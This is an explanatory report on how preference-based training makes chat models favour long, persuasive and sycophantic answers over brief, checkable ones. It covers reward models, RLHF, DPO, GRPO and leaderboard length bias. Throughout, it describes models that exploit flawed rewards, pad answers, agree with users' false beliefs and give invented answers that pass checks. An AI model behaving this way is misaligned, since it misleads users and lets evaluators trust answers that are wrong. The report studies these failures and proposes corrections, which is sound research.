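# Training AI systems to give brief, checkable answers rather than persuasive long-form output

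## How chat models are trained, and what makes an answer checkable

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, which are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train them in stages, and in the later stages they reward answers that human or AI judges prefer. A model can earn that reward with correct answers, but also with answers that are longer, more agreeable or more convincing than the facts warrant. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train models to give short answers, give answers that a reader can verify, and state uncertainty plainly. These are separate goals, and progress on one can set back another.

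Swiss women gained the vote in federal elections in 1971. Suppose two models are asked for the year. One answers in a single sentence that it was 1959, citing the Swiss Federal Chancellery's record of the vote of 1 February that year. The other writes a fluent 200-word essay explaining that male voters had to approve the change in a referendum, that the canton of Vaud gave women the cantonal vote in 1959, and that Appenzell Innerrhoden did not do so until 1990. Halfway through, in a subordinate clause, it also states that women had voted federally since 1959.

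A reader who doubts the single sentence can open the record and find within a minute that two-thirds of the voters, all of them men, rejected the proposal. A reader of the essay has to find the clause that answers the question, then search for evidence the essay doesn't supply. The essay's claims about Vaud and Appenzell are the obvious ones to look up, and because they are true, each successful lookup makes the wrong date seem more reliable. Brevity helped the first reader a little by leaving only one claim to check, but the source helped more. With a bare "1959", the reader would have had to search for evidence, and a link at the right clause would have made the essay almost as easy to correct.

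### Brief, checkable, persuasive, honest

A brief answer has few words. An answer is checkable if a given reader or checker can determine whether it is true with the time and tools available, so the same answer may be checkable for an auditor but not for a customer. A persuasive answer makes the reader more likely to believe its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. An honest answer matches the model's best estimate and expresses no more confidence than that estimate supports. It can still be wrong, since a model whose training texts all gave the same wrong year would be honest in repeating it. Researchers can't read a model's best estimate directly, so they often measure calibration, which is whether answers given with 80% confidence, for example, are right about 80% of the time.

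A one-word answer can be hard to check. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), a paper on supervising models whose work people cannot easily verify, gives the example of a model that must use hundreds of pages of records to determine which laws a company has violated. If the model answers "none", the reader has to go through all the records to check the answer.

A formal proof can run to thousands of lines and remain fully checkable, because a program called a proof assistant tests every inference against fixed rules. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that the formal theorem may not match the informal claim it came from, so a person still has to compare the two.

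Zhang and colleagues treat checking as a problem of limited resources. In their setup, a person questions a language model, accepts its claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it at the first failure. The review meets their standard if it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and accepts a true claim from a model that answers honestly with probability at least 1 − γ. Whether a person has the resources for such a review depends on how likely a single check is to expose an error, and that likelihood differs greatly between two of their examples.

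Random checks save work only when a single error would make a large share of the possible tests fail. For example, a reader can test whether a matrix C is the product of A and B by multiplying both sides of the equation AB = C by a random vector of zeros and ones and comparing the results. A wrong C passes one such test at most half the time, and five tests at most one time in 32. Random checks work less well for a conference schedule with J requirements. If the schedule has a conflict, an organiser who checks one requirement at random will catch it with probability at least 1/J. With 100 requirements and a single conflict, the organiser needs 299 independent random picks to push the chance of missing it below 5%, which is about three times the work of going through the list once.

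Readers also make mistakes when checking. If a reader does each check correctly 98% of the time, a true claim that must pass 20 checks may be accepted only about two-thirds of the time. More checking is therefore not always better, and breaking a long argument into small steps helps only if each step becomes easy enough to judge reliably. It is still unclear how easy that is for real readers, because the simulations by Zhang and colleagues used a second language model in place of a human reader.

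An answer can pass a check and still be false, so a check makes an answer checkable only if it helps show whether the answer is true. *Show Your Work* (2026) tested ten small open models on questions about US company filings and found that 73 invented answers passed every automatic check, with between 0 and 24 per model.

Persuasion and checkability are most easily confused in explanations. An explanation gives the reader more to inspect, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer, and a plausible one can mislead. Zhang and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues (2024) in which explanations from a language model made people faster but also led them to accept wrong answers that seemed convincing. Explanations help when they have parts the reader can test without trusting the author, such as a page reference or a calculation to repeat.

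Many current models also write a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training methods described below, gives an example in which the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 writes several paragraphs of notes on imagery and rhyme before producing a short poem about a goldfish. On harder problems the notes can take thousands of tokens, and in models trained this way, longer reasoning is associated with better results. This reasoning is separate from the visible answer, so a model can reason for ten thousand tokens and then print one sentence with a source, leaving the reader only that sentence to judge. In the rest of this report, brevity and checkability refer to the visible answer.

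### From predicting text to pleasing a judge

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model has learned a great deal but answers questions poorly. Lambert gives the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about Jeb Bush, John McCain and internet gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same network, answers in two sentences that give the president's name and the dates of both terms.

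Developers next fine-tune the model on examples, which are prompts paired with good answers, by training it to predict the answers. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for the field, used on the order of 10,000 examples at this stage. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other models.

Good answers are easier to recognise than to write, so developers then have a judge compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer was only judged better than the alternative. The two answers may both be correct or both be wrong.

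From many such choices developers train a reward model, which gives every answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The usual recipe follows the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

P(judge prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change them. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the pairs, which pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's.

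This formula has no term for whether an answer is true. If judges prefer a certain wrong answer to the right one 70% of the time, the wrong answer's best-fitting score is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points.

### What optimisation does with the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the model to score highly. The model in training, which the field calls the policy and writes as π, answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this would drag the policy far from the text on which the reward model's scores mean anything. A penalty therefore ties it to the starting model π₀:

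maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The weight β sets the price of moving away, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. (Some papers, among them Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the letter for the inverse quantity.)

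This objective has an exact solution, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, take as the starting point for their analysis of biased rewards:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Let q be the right-hand side divided by Z, its sum over all answers. For each prompt, the objective then equals β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ q). Since Z does not depend on π and a KL divergence is never negative, the best policy is q. It can still give every answer the starting model could have given, with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

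The exponential has large consequences for small biases. Return to the judges who prefer the wrong answer 70% of the time, and suppose that the starting model gives the right answer nine times out of ten and that wrong answer otherwise. The optimum then looks like this (the case is invented, the arithmetic is exact up to rounding):

| β | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| starting model | 10% |
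| 1 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 0.25 | 77% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% |

If judges favour one kind of answer 70–30, the optimised model gives that kind almost every time. Real training runs do not land exactly on the optimum, which Shapira and colleagues describe as an idealisation that standard algorithms approximate if they run close to convergence with a flexible enough model. The values of β also mean little on their own, because doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β. But in general, stronger optimisation produces more of whatever the judges reward by mistake, so if they lean towards long answers, or towards answers that agree with the user, the model will too.

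Another method, best-of-N selection, leaves the model unchanged. The system draws N answers, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. Increasing N favors high-scoring answers more strongly, much as decreasing β does.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. This is possible because the formula for the optimal policy can be solved for the reward, which equals β · log(π/π₀) plus a term that is the same for both answers in a pair and so cancels when they are compared.

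Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is an algorithm for the reinforcement learning step. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, then makes answers with above-average rewards for the group more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them, so many developers drop problems that the model always or never solves.

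Verifiable rewards replace the judge with a program or a reference answer. A model asked for the sum of the primes below 20 gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, it gets 1 if the program passes its tests. Lambert reports that models are so much less prone to exploit these rewards than learned ones that many developers drop the KL penalty.

But they have a gap too, because the reward depends only on the final answer, here the 77, and not on the text around it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, notes that a checker of final answers gives the same score to a careful derivation and to a lucky guess with an invented derivation attached.

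### The judge who cannot check

Developers now combine these methods. DeepSeek trained R1 for a long phase on reasoning problems with verifiable rewards, then finished with a mixture of verifiable rewards and preference reward models. The mixture is hard to avoid because programs can score arithmetic and code but not most of what people ask a chat model, such as whether a contract is risky, what a symptom might mean, or which interpretation of a historical event is best supported. A person or a model has to read and judge the answers to such questions.

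A preference reward measures a judge's opinion of an answer. That opinion mostly matches the truth when the judge can verify the answer. Otherwise, the score reflects whatever made the answer seem right, and the policy learns to supply it. Wang and colleagues describe the typical result as a model that looks good under evaluation without meeting the goal behind it. Shapira and colleagues distinguish this problem from that of a program that rewards wrong answers, which has a specification error that someone can repair. A preference reward that favours wrong answers may accurately reflect its judges' preferences, in which case more data from the same judges will only reproduce their bias more precisely.

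One response is to make the answers easier to judge. Some researchers do this by training models against a weaker verifier, although Kim and Lee (2026) note in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that this can reduce accuracy. Without some such method, answers become harder to judge as tasks become more demanding. If a judge who has not read the records compares the one-word answer "none" with a confident three-page memo on the company's violations, the judge can report only which was more convincing.

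## Why reward models came to favour long answers

Raters can see how long an answer is without checking its content. Wang and colleagues suggest that raters who struggle to evaluate a complex answer take its length as a sign of thoroughness, and that longer answers therefore tend to get higher ratings. This preference is usually slight, but it can become very strong once a reward model has learned it and a policy has trained against that reward model.

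Suppose two answers to the same prompt are equally good, but the reward model scores the longer one 0.3 points higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap corresponds to judges picking the longer answer σ(0.3) ≈ 57% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance in a hundred choices. But at β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer against the shorter one by exp(0.3/0.1) = e³, or about 20. If the starting model wrote the two equally often, the trained model writes the longer one 95% of the time. If extending the answer further earned another 0.3 points, the odds of the longest version against the shortest would be multiplied by about 400.

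### How much of the reward was length

Real preference data favour longer answers by about this much. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this preference in three public datasets and followed it through the rest of training. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from StackExchange, with preferences inferred from upvotes. RLCD contains dialogues in which a language model wrote both answers, using a prompt that asked for something unhelpful to produce the worse one. For each dataset, they trained a reward model, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model against it using the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation).

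| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The reward models favoured long answers far more strongly than the data did. WebGPT had the weakest preference for longer answers of the three datasets, yet its reward model had the strongest correlation between score and length, measured among eight answers to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues traced this to the way reward models learn. On most pairs, the two scores stayed close throughout training, which suggests that the models could learn little from those pairs. The models became confident mostly on pairs where the longer answer was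 the preferred one. When a model was confidently wrong, it had nearly always picked the longer answer.

Balancing the data did not reliably fix this. The researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT it disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Some of that loss may come from having fewer training pairs, but it also suggests the original model had learned little besides length. Results were more encouraging on Stack, where a policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers than the starting model and still won 57% of comparisons against a policy trained with the standard reward model.

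The last row of the table comes from sorting answers into groups by length, each 20 tokens wide, and comparing the average reward before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, or about 2% of the overall gain. That share is uncertain because training lengthened the answers so much that few groups contained answers from both models. With a stronger KL penalty (β = 0.12 instead of 0.04), the groups overlapped more and the share rose to 15%. The high figure for Stack also calls for caution, because its answers were already near the maximum length and had little room to grow.

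Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content altogether:

R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|

The reward is highest when the answer has exactly L tokens, with L set above the starting model's average length. Policies trained on it beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, while policies trained with the real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. Language models simulated the human judges, and the researchers acknowledge that these models may also have had a length bias. Even so, a reward model that had learned much about quality should have beaten a length-only reward by more than this.

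DPO has the same weakness, although it uses no separate reward model. Singhal and colleagues report that it is also associated with longer answers, and Wang and colleagues describe length shortcuts that appear as DPO training continues. One possible reason is in the formula, which raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. An answer's log-probability is a sum with one term per token, so a long answer gives training more terms to adjust. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO is sensitive to length, and a modified version that shortens answers by 10–40%.

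### Information or padding

Longer answers may be better because they contain more, and Singhal and colleagues accept that it can be legitimate to optimise for length. Sorting answers by length can't show whether the extra text is useful, because a paragraph with a necessary warning and a paragraph of filler both move an answer into a longer group, and the method attributes any extra reward to length in either case.

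The experiment with the length formula is more informative because it included a comparison with answers that were long by chance. The researchers drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT, these averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons against ordinary answers. The policy trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Its answers won more often despite being shorter, so training for length must have changed something besides their length.

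Singhal and colleagues think the KL penalty led the policy to reach the target length with more descriptive text rather than repetition. The starting model would rarely repeat itself to fill space, so the penalty discourages the policy from doing so. When they removed the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD grew even longer, but the win rates fell to 53% and 51%. This supports the view that some of the added length was content. It does not show that the content was true, because the win rates only measure which answers the simulated judges preferred.

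*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of length from that of correctness by varying the length of correct solutions to grade-school maths problems, whose answers are easy to verify. For each problem, a small Llama model produced a wrong solution, averaging 184 words, and a correct one, averaging 171. The same model then rewrote the correct solution with more explanation, which raised its average length to 477 words. A reward model should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether the correct one is concise or verbose.

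None of the five reward models they tested did so:

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, verbose correct answer | Direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | favours long |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | penalises long |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | penalises long |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | penalises long |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | penalises long |

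DeBERTa, a model from 2023, favours long answers. When it compares two maths solutions of similar length, it picks the correct one no more often than chance, but it scores well when the correct one is long. The four newer models are biased against long answers. Their developers curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. Rewriting a correct solution at greater length lowers AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy by 25 percentage points.

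The heavy penalty in the table does not show that newer reward models favour short answers in general. Fein and colleagues also had each model score 64 answers to each of several hundred everyday prompts. The three Skywork models gave slightly higher scores to longer answers, with correlations between length and score of 0.07 to 0.13, while AllenAI-Llama-8B gave them slightly lower scores, with a correlation of −0.06. Among 64 ordinary solutions to the same maths problem, all four correlations were within 0.03 of zero. The penalty therefore seems to apply to solutions stretched to nearly three times their natural length, and a developer who tested only ordinary solutions would probably miss it.

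Correlations between length and score over a whole benchmark are harder to interpret. On RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, all five models tended to score longer answers higher, including the four that penalised verbose maths solutions. This may reflect quality as well as bias, because some prompts need longer answers than others and a better answer may be longer for good reasons. Fein and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues (2025), who try to separate the two by splitting judges' preferences into how desirable an answer is and how much information it carries.

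Fein and colleagues also found that they could remove much of the bias without retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, and computes the score from it. They averaged these lists over verbose correct solutions and over concise ones, took the difference as a direction p (scaled to length 1), and subtracted the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

After this change, AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on verbose solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%. DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, about the same as its accuracy on concise solutions, so its earlier high score had come from favouring length. When the reward models were used to pick the best of 64 solutions to new maths problems, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, and almost all of that gain came from DeBERTa.

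The content of the extra words also affects the reward. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before a correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Training a policy on such rewards encourages it to add explanation and leave out expressions of doubt.

### AI judges and public leaderboards

Developers also use language models as judges to compare finished systems, and these judges favour longer answers too. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, has a model answer 805 instructions and asks GPT-4 Turbo whether it prefers those answers to baseline answers that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. Its designers controlled for the order of the answers but not for their length, because human judges had shown a similar bias in the data they analysed. But once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, developers had a reason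 to optimise for it.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily asking for shorter or longer answers could change a model's win rate. It compared GPT-4 Turbo's answers with the same model's standard answers, so the win rate with an unchanged prompt was 50% by definition. Asking the model to be as concise as possible while keeping the necessary information cut the rate to 22.9%, and asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

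Their correction is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choices:

P(model m beats baseline b on instruction x) = σ(θₘ − θ_b + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ)

The first two terms stand for the general quality of the two models. Δ is the difference in length between their answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. The last term allows for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set Δ to zero and recalculate the win rate. The result estimates how often the model would win if both answers had the same length.

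With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three prompts. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places on the leaderboard. The largest losses were among open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that some had benefited from the judge's bias.

A developer could game the correction by cutting answers short on instructions where a model does badly, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length and cancel them. Dubois and colleagues therefore penalise large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first.

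Some sensitivity to length also remains. The older GPT-4 still scored 21.6% when asked to be concise and 33.8% when asked for detail, a spread of 12 points compared with 14 before the correction. The concise answers may have left out useful things, but the regression can't be used to check this because it has no measure of information. If a model writes more on some instructions and wins there because the additional material is useful, the length term can attribute those wins to length, and setting Δ to zero then removes them from the score.

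Dubois and colleagues judge their correction by how closely the resulting rankings match those on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. But those users may also be swayed by surface features, as the researchers concede, so agreement with them is weak evidence that a ranking is free of length bias.

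The Arena's operators introduced a similar correction, called style control, in 2024. The Arena calculates ratings from votes with a Bradley–Terry model, and style control adds a term for differences in presentation:

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ · s)

Here s contains the differences between the two answers in length and in their use of headings, bold text and lists, and γ contains the weight of each difference. The ranking uses only the θ values. AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model, while style control estimates one set of weights for all of them. Both corrections remove the effect of anything that correlates with length, including useful detail.

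In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised an Arena score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it in second place. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that differed from the model people could download, and its answers were conspicuously long, chatty and full of emojis. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, published more than 2,000 of the votes with the answers and said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. The downloadable version ranked around 32nd when LMArena added it. The two versions differed in more than length, so the gap doesn't measure length bias alone, but it shows how far a leaderboard position can depend on tuning a model to the voters.

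### Long wrong answers without a judge

Models trained with verifiable rewards also write more as training goes on, even though a program that checks a final answer gives no credit for length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that part of this growth can come from an averaging step in GRPO, though developers often take the growth as a sign that the model is learning to reason at length.

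For each answer in a group, GRPO first computes an advantage, A, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If half the answers in a group are right, each right answer has A = 1 and each wrong one A = −1. The algorithm then averages over the tokens of each answer, so the push on a single token is proportional to:

A / (number of tokens in the answer)

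Every wrong answer gets the same reward, but each token gets a push of −1/200 in a 200-token wrong answer and only −1/2,000 in a 2,000-token one. Training therefore discourages short wrong answers more strongly than long ones, which gives a model that often fails an incentive to write longer wrong answers. Among right answers, training favours the short ones, because their tokens get a larger positive push.

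Liu and colleagues propose a version of GRPO called Dr. GRPO, which divides each answer's loss by a constant instead of by its number of tokens, so that every token counts equally however long the answer is. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. They compared the two methods by training a small Qwen model on competition maths. With both, answers became longer as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept growing after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth, and its wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter, with no loss of accuracy.

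Implementations of PPO can have the same problem as GRPO. PPO as originally defined does not divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found the division in all five open-source implementations they examined. However, it may have little effect on accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), which studied the separate effects of learning from right and wrong answers, found the same pattern of results with the corrected algorithm as with the standard one.

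Most of this growth is probably in the reasoning, not the visible answer. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the model wrote its reasoning before its answer, and the token count covered both. Reasoning usually makes up most of such a response, so the visible answer may stay short. That changes if a developer uses GRPO with a preference reward model, as in the mixed training described earlier. The division by length then applies to text that the reward model also scores, and any bias the reward model has toward long answers adds to the effect.

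## Why training on human preferences increases agreement with the user

Reward models can learn to favour agreement much as they learn to favour length, but agreement is harder to measure. A program can count the words in an answer without seeing the question. Sycophancy means endorsing the user's view against facts or sound judgement, so recognising it requires knowing what the user believes and whether it is true. In an example from Shapira and colleagues, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think the answer is yes. Replying "yes" is sycophantic because muscle tissue doesn't become fat. If the user had asked whether unused muscle shrinks, the same "yes" would be correct.

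### When optimisation increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out when optimising a reward makes a model endorse false beliefs more often. They start from the optimal policy described earlier, which multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(r/β)/Z. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let A be 1 for an answer that endorses it and 0 for an answer that corrects it. Training then changes the share of endorsing answers by

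Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance and Z, the mean of exp(r/β), are both calculated over the starting model's answers. Z is always positive, so sycophancy increases exactly when the covariance is positive. This happens when endorsing answers have a higher mean exp(r/β) than corrections.

Training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β)/Z, so the trained model's share of endorsing answers equals the starting model's average of A · exp(r/β)/Z. The starting model's own share is its average of A. Because the factor exp(r/β)/Z averages 1 under the starting model, the difference between the two shares is the covariance of A with that factor.

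Write p for the starting share of endorsing answers, m₁ for their mean exp(r/β), and m₀ for the mean among corrections. The formula becomes

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, with Z = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀

Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers endorse the muscle myth, with m₁ = 1.5 and m₀ = 1.2. Then Z = 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1.2 = 1.29, and the change is 0.21 × 0.3 / 1.29, or about 0.049, so the share rises from 30% to about 35%.

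The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting model is evenly split and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same answer. A model that endorsed the myth only 1% of the time would move to 1.25% under the same rewards. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user's stance, is largely unaffected. That holds for rewards like these, but strong enough optimisation can overcome the confidence. Training multiplies the odds of endorsement by m₁/m₀, here 1.25. If all endorsing answers have one reward and all corrections another, cutting β to a tenth raises this ratio to its tenth power, about 9.3. An endorsement rate of 30% would then rise to 80%, and a rate of 1% would rise to 8.6%.

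When optimisation is weak, only the mean rewards matter, and sycophancy rises if endorsing answers have the higher mean. Stronger optimisation can reverse the direction, because exp(r/β) grows so fast that a few answers with very high rewards dominate the average. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every endorsing answer has a reward of 1, most corrections have 0 and a few corrections have a high reward. If, for example, one correction in ten has a reward of 5 and 30% of answers endorse the belief at the start, the endorsing share rises to 31% under weaker optimisation (β = 10) but falls to 7% under stronger optimisation (β = 1). Rare endorsements with very high rewards can have the opposite effect, so the results of weak optimisation don't reliably predict those of stronger optimisation.

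Best-of-N selection follows the same pattern without any training. The share of endorsing answers changes by N · Cov(A, U^(N−1)), where U is the fraction of the model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. For large N, U^(N−1) is close to zero for all but the top-scoring answers, so whether the share rises or falls depends on whether endorsing answers are over-represented among them.

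### From the judges to the reward

Optimisation amplifies a bias that the reward already has towards agreeing with the user. To find the source of this bias, Shapira and colleagues consider pairs of answers in which one endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they take the log-odds that a judge prefers the endorsement, ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability of that preference. If the judges' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, the average of these log-odds is positive exactly when the learned reward is higher, on average, for endorsements. If the fit is imperfect, a positive average still implies a biased reward as long as the average is large compared with the reward model's error on such pairs.

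The learned reward can favour corrections even when endorsements win most comparisons. Suppose that 80% of endorsements beat a correction 65% of the time, while the other 20% are so crude that they win only 5% of the time. Endorsements then win 53% of all comparisons. But a 65% chance of winning is +0.6 in log-odds and a 5% chance is −2.9, so the weighted average is about −0.1, which slightly favours corrections.

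A judge might prefer an answer that endorses the user's belief because it feels kinder or more supportive, even if the judge doesn't share that belief. Or the judge might share the user's misconception and pick the answer that looks right. If shared misconceptions are a large part of the problem, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it.

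The best-known evidence that judges favour agreement comes from Anthropic's *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023). The paper reports sycophancy in all five AI assistants tested and analyses about 15,000 human comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. A language model labelled the answers for features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, and a regression estimated how much each feature contributed to the judges' choices. Other things being equal, judges were more likely to choose the answer that matched what the user believed.

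Three years later, in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) returned to the same dataset, along with two others, and separated warranted agreement from unwarranted. They used a language model to rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation and to judge whether the user's claim was valid. The model's judgments matched human judgments about 92% of the time. The other two datasets were Chatbot Arena, which contains votes from people who asked the models their own questions, and Community Alignment, which contains choices by annotators in five countries.

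| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap between more and less, in points | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

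Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. HH-RLHF fits that description fairly well, but Chatbot Arena doesn't, because its voters favoured agreement most when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. The conjecture about people judging answers to their own prompts would predict this difference, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test it.

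A weak preference in the data can also affect a reward model more than its size suggests. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of comparisons in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The preference for longer answers in WebGPT was weaker, yet it produced a reward model that depended heavily on length. Even warranted agreement may do some harm, because a reward model trained on many answers that praise users for being right may learn to favor agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking the balance of valid and invalid claims in the data before training on it.

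### What reward models learned

Shapira and colleagues measured how often three public reward models favor answers that agree with the user. In their prompts, the user either suggested a wrong answer to a factual question or replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to correct the user. The supportive answers had a higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The three reward models gave similar results, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

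The reward favoured correction on the other 60–70% of prompts, so optimisation should reduce sycophancy there. As N grew in best-of-N selection, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the rest, as predicted. The net effect on a model therefore depends on the mix of prompts. Shapira and colleagues compared only one pair of models over the full set of prompts, and the version trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than its starting model.

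The 30–40% figure may overstate the preference for agreement itself, because instructions to support the user also change how an answer sounds. Shapira and colleagues did not control for the answer's emotional tone or its length, which has its own measured link to sycophancy. Fein and colleagues found that reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt, even when those answers are correct, so a confident "yes, you're right" might score well for its confidence. This problem affects the best-of-N test less, because a model wrote those answers without special instructions.

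AI judges can introduce the same bias as human judges, although Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports a move towards written rules or AI judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues started from 3,602 values, such as empathy and social harmony, and deliberately picked 20 that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small Llama model with GRPO, using grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed a value. After 1,000 steps, emphasising the values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. Among values picked at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it, so the experiment shows that well-meant grading instructions can increase sycophancy, but not that they usually do.

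### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to correct the reward directly. On prompts that contain a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty from every answer that endorses it:

r′ = r − λA, with λ = max(0, β · ln(m₁/m₀))

In the muscle example, λ is β · ln(1.25), or about 0.22β. Subtracting λ from the reward of every endorsing answer divides the weight of those answers by 1.25, which lowers m₁ from 1.5 to 1.2. Endorsements and corrections now have equal average weight, so the share of endorsements stays at 30%. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy among all policies that endorse the belief no more often than the starting model does. The penalty doesn't reduce sycophancy that was present before RLHF, and λ is zero where training would have reduced sycophancy anyway.

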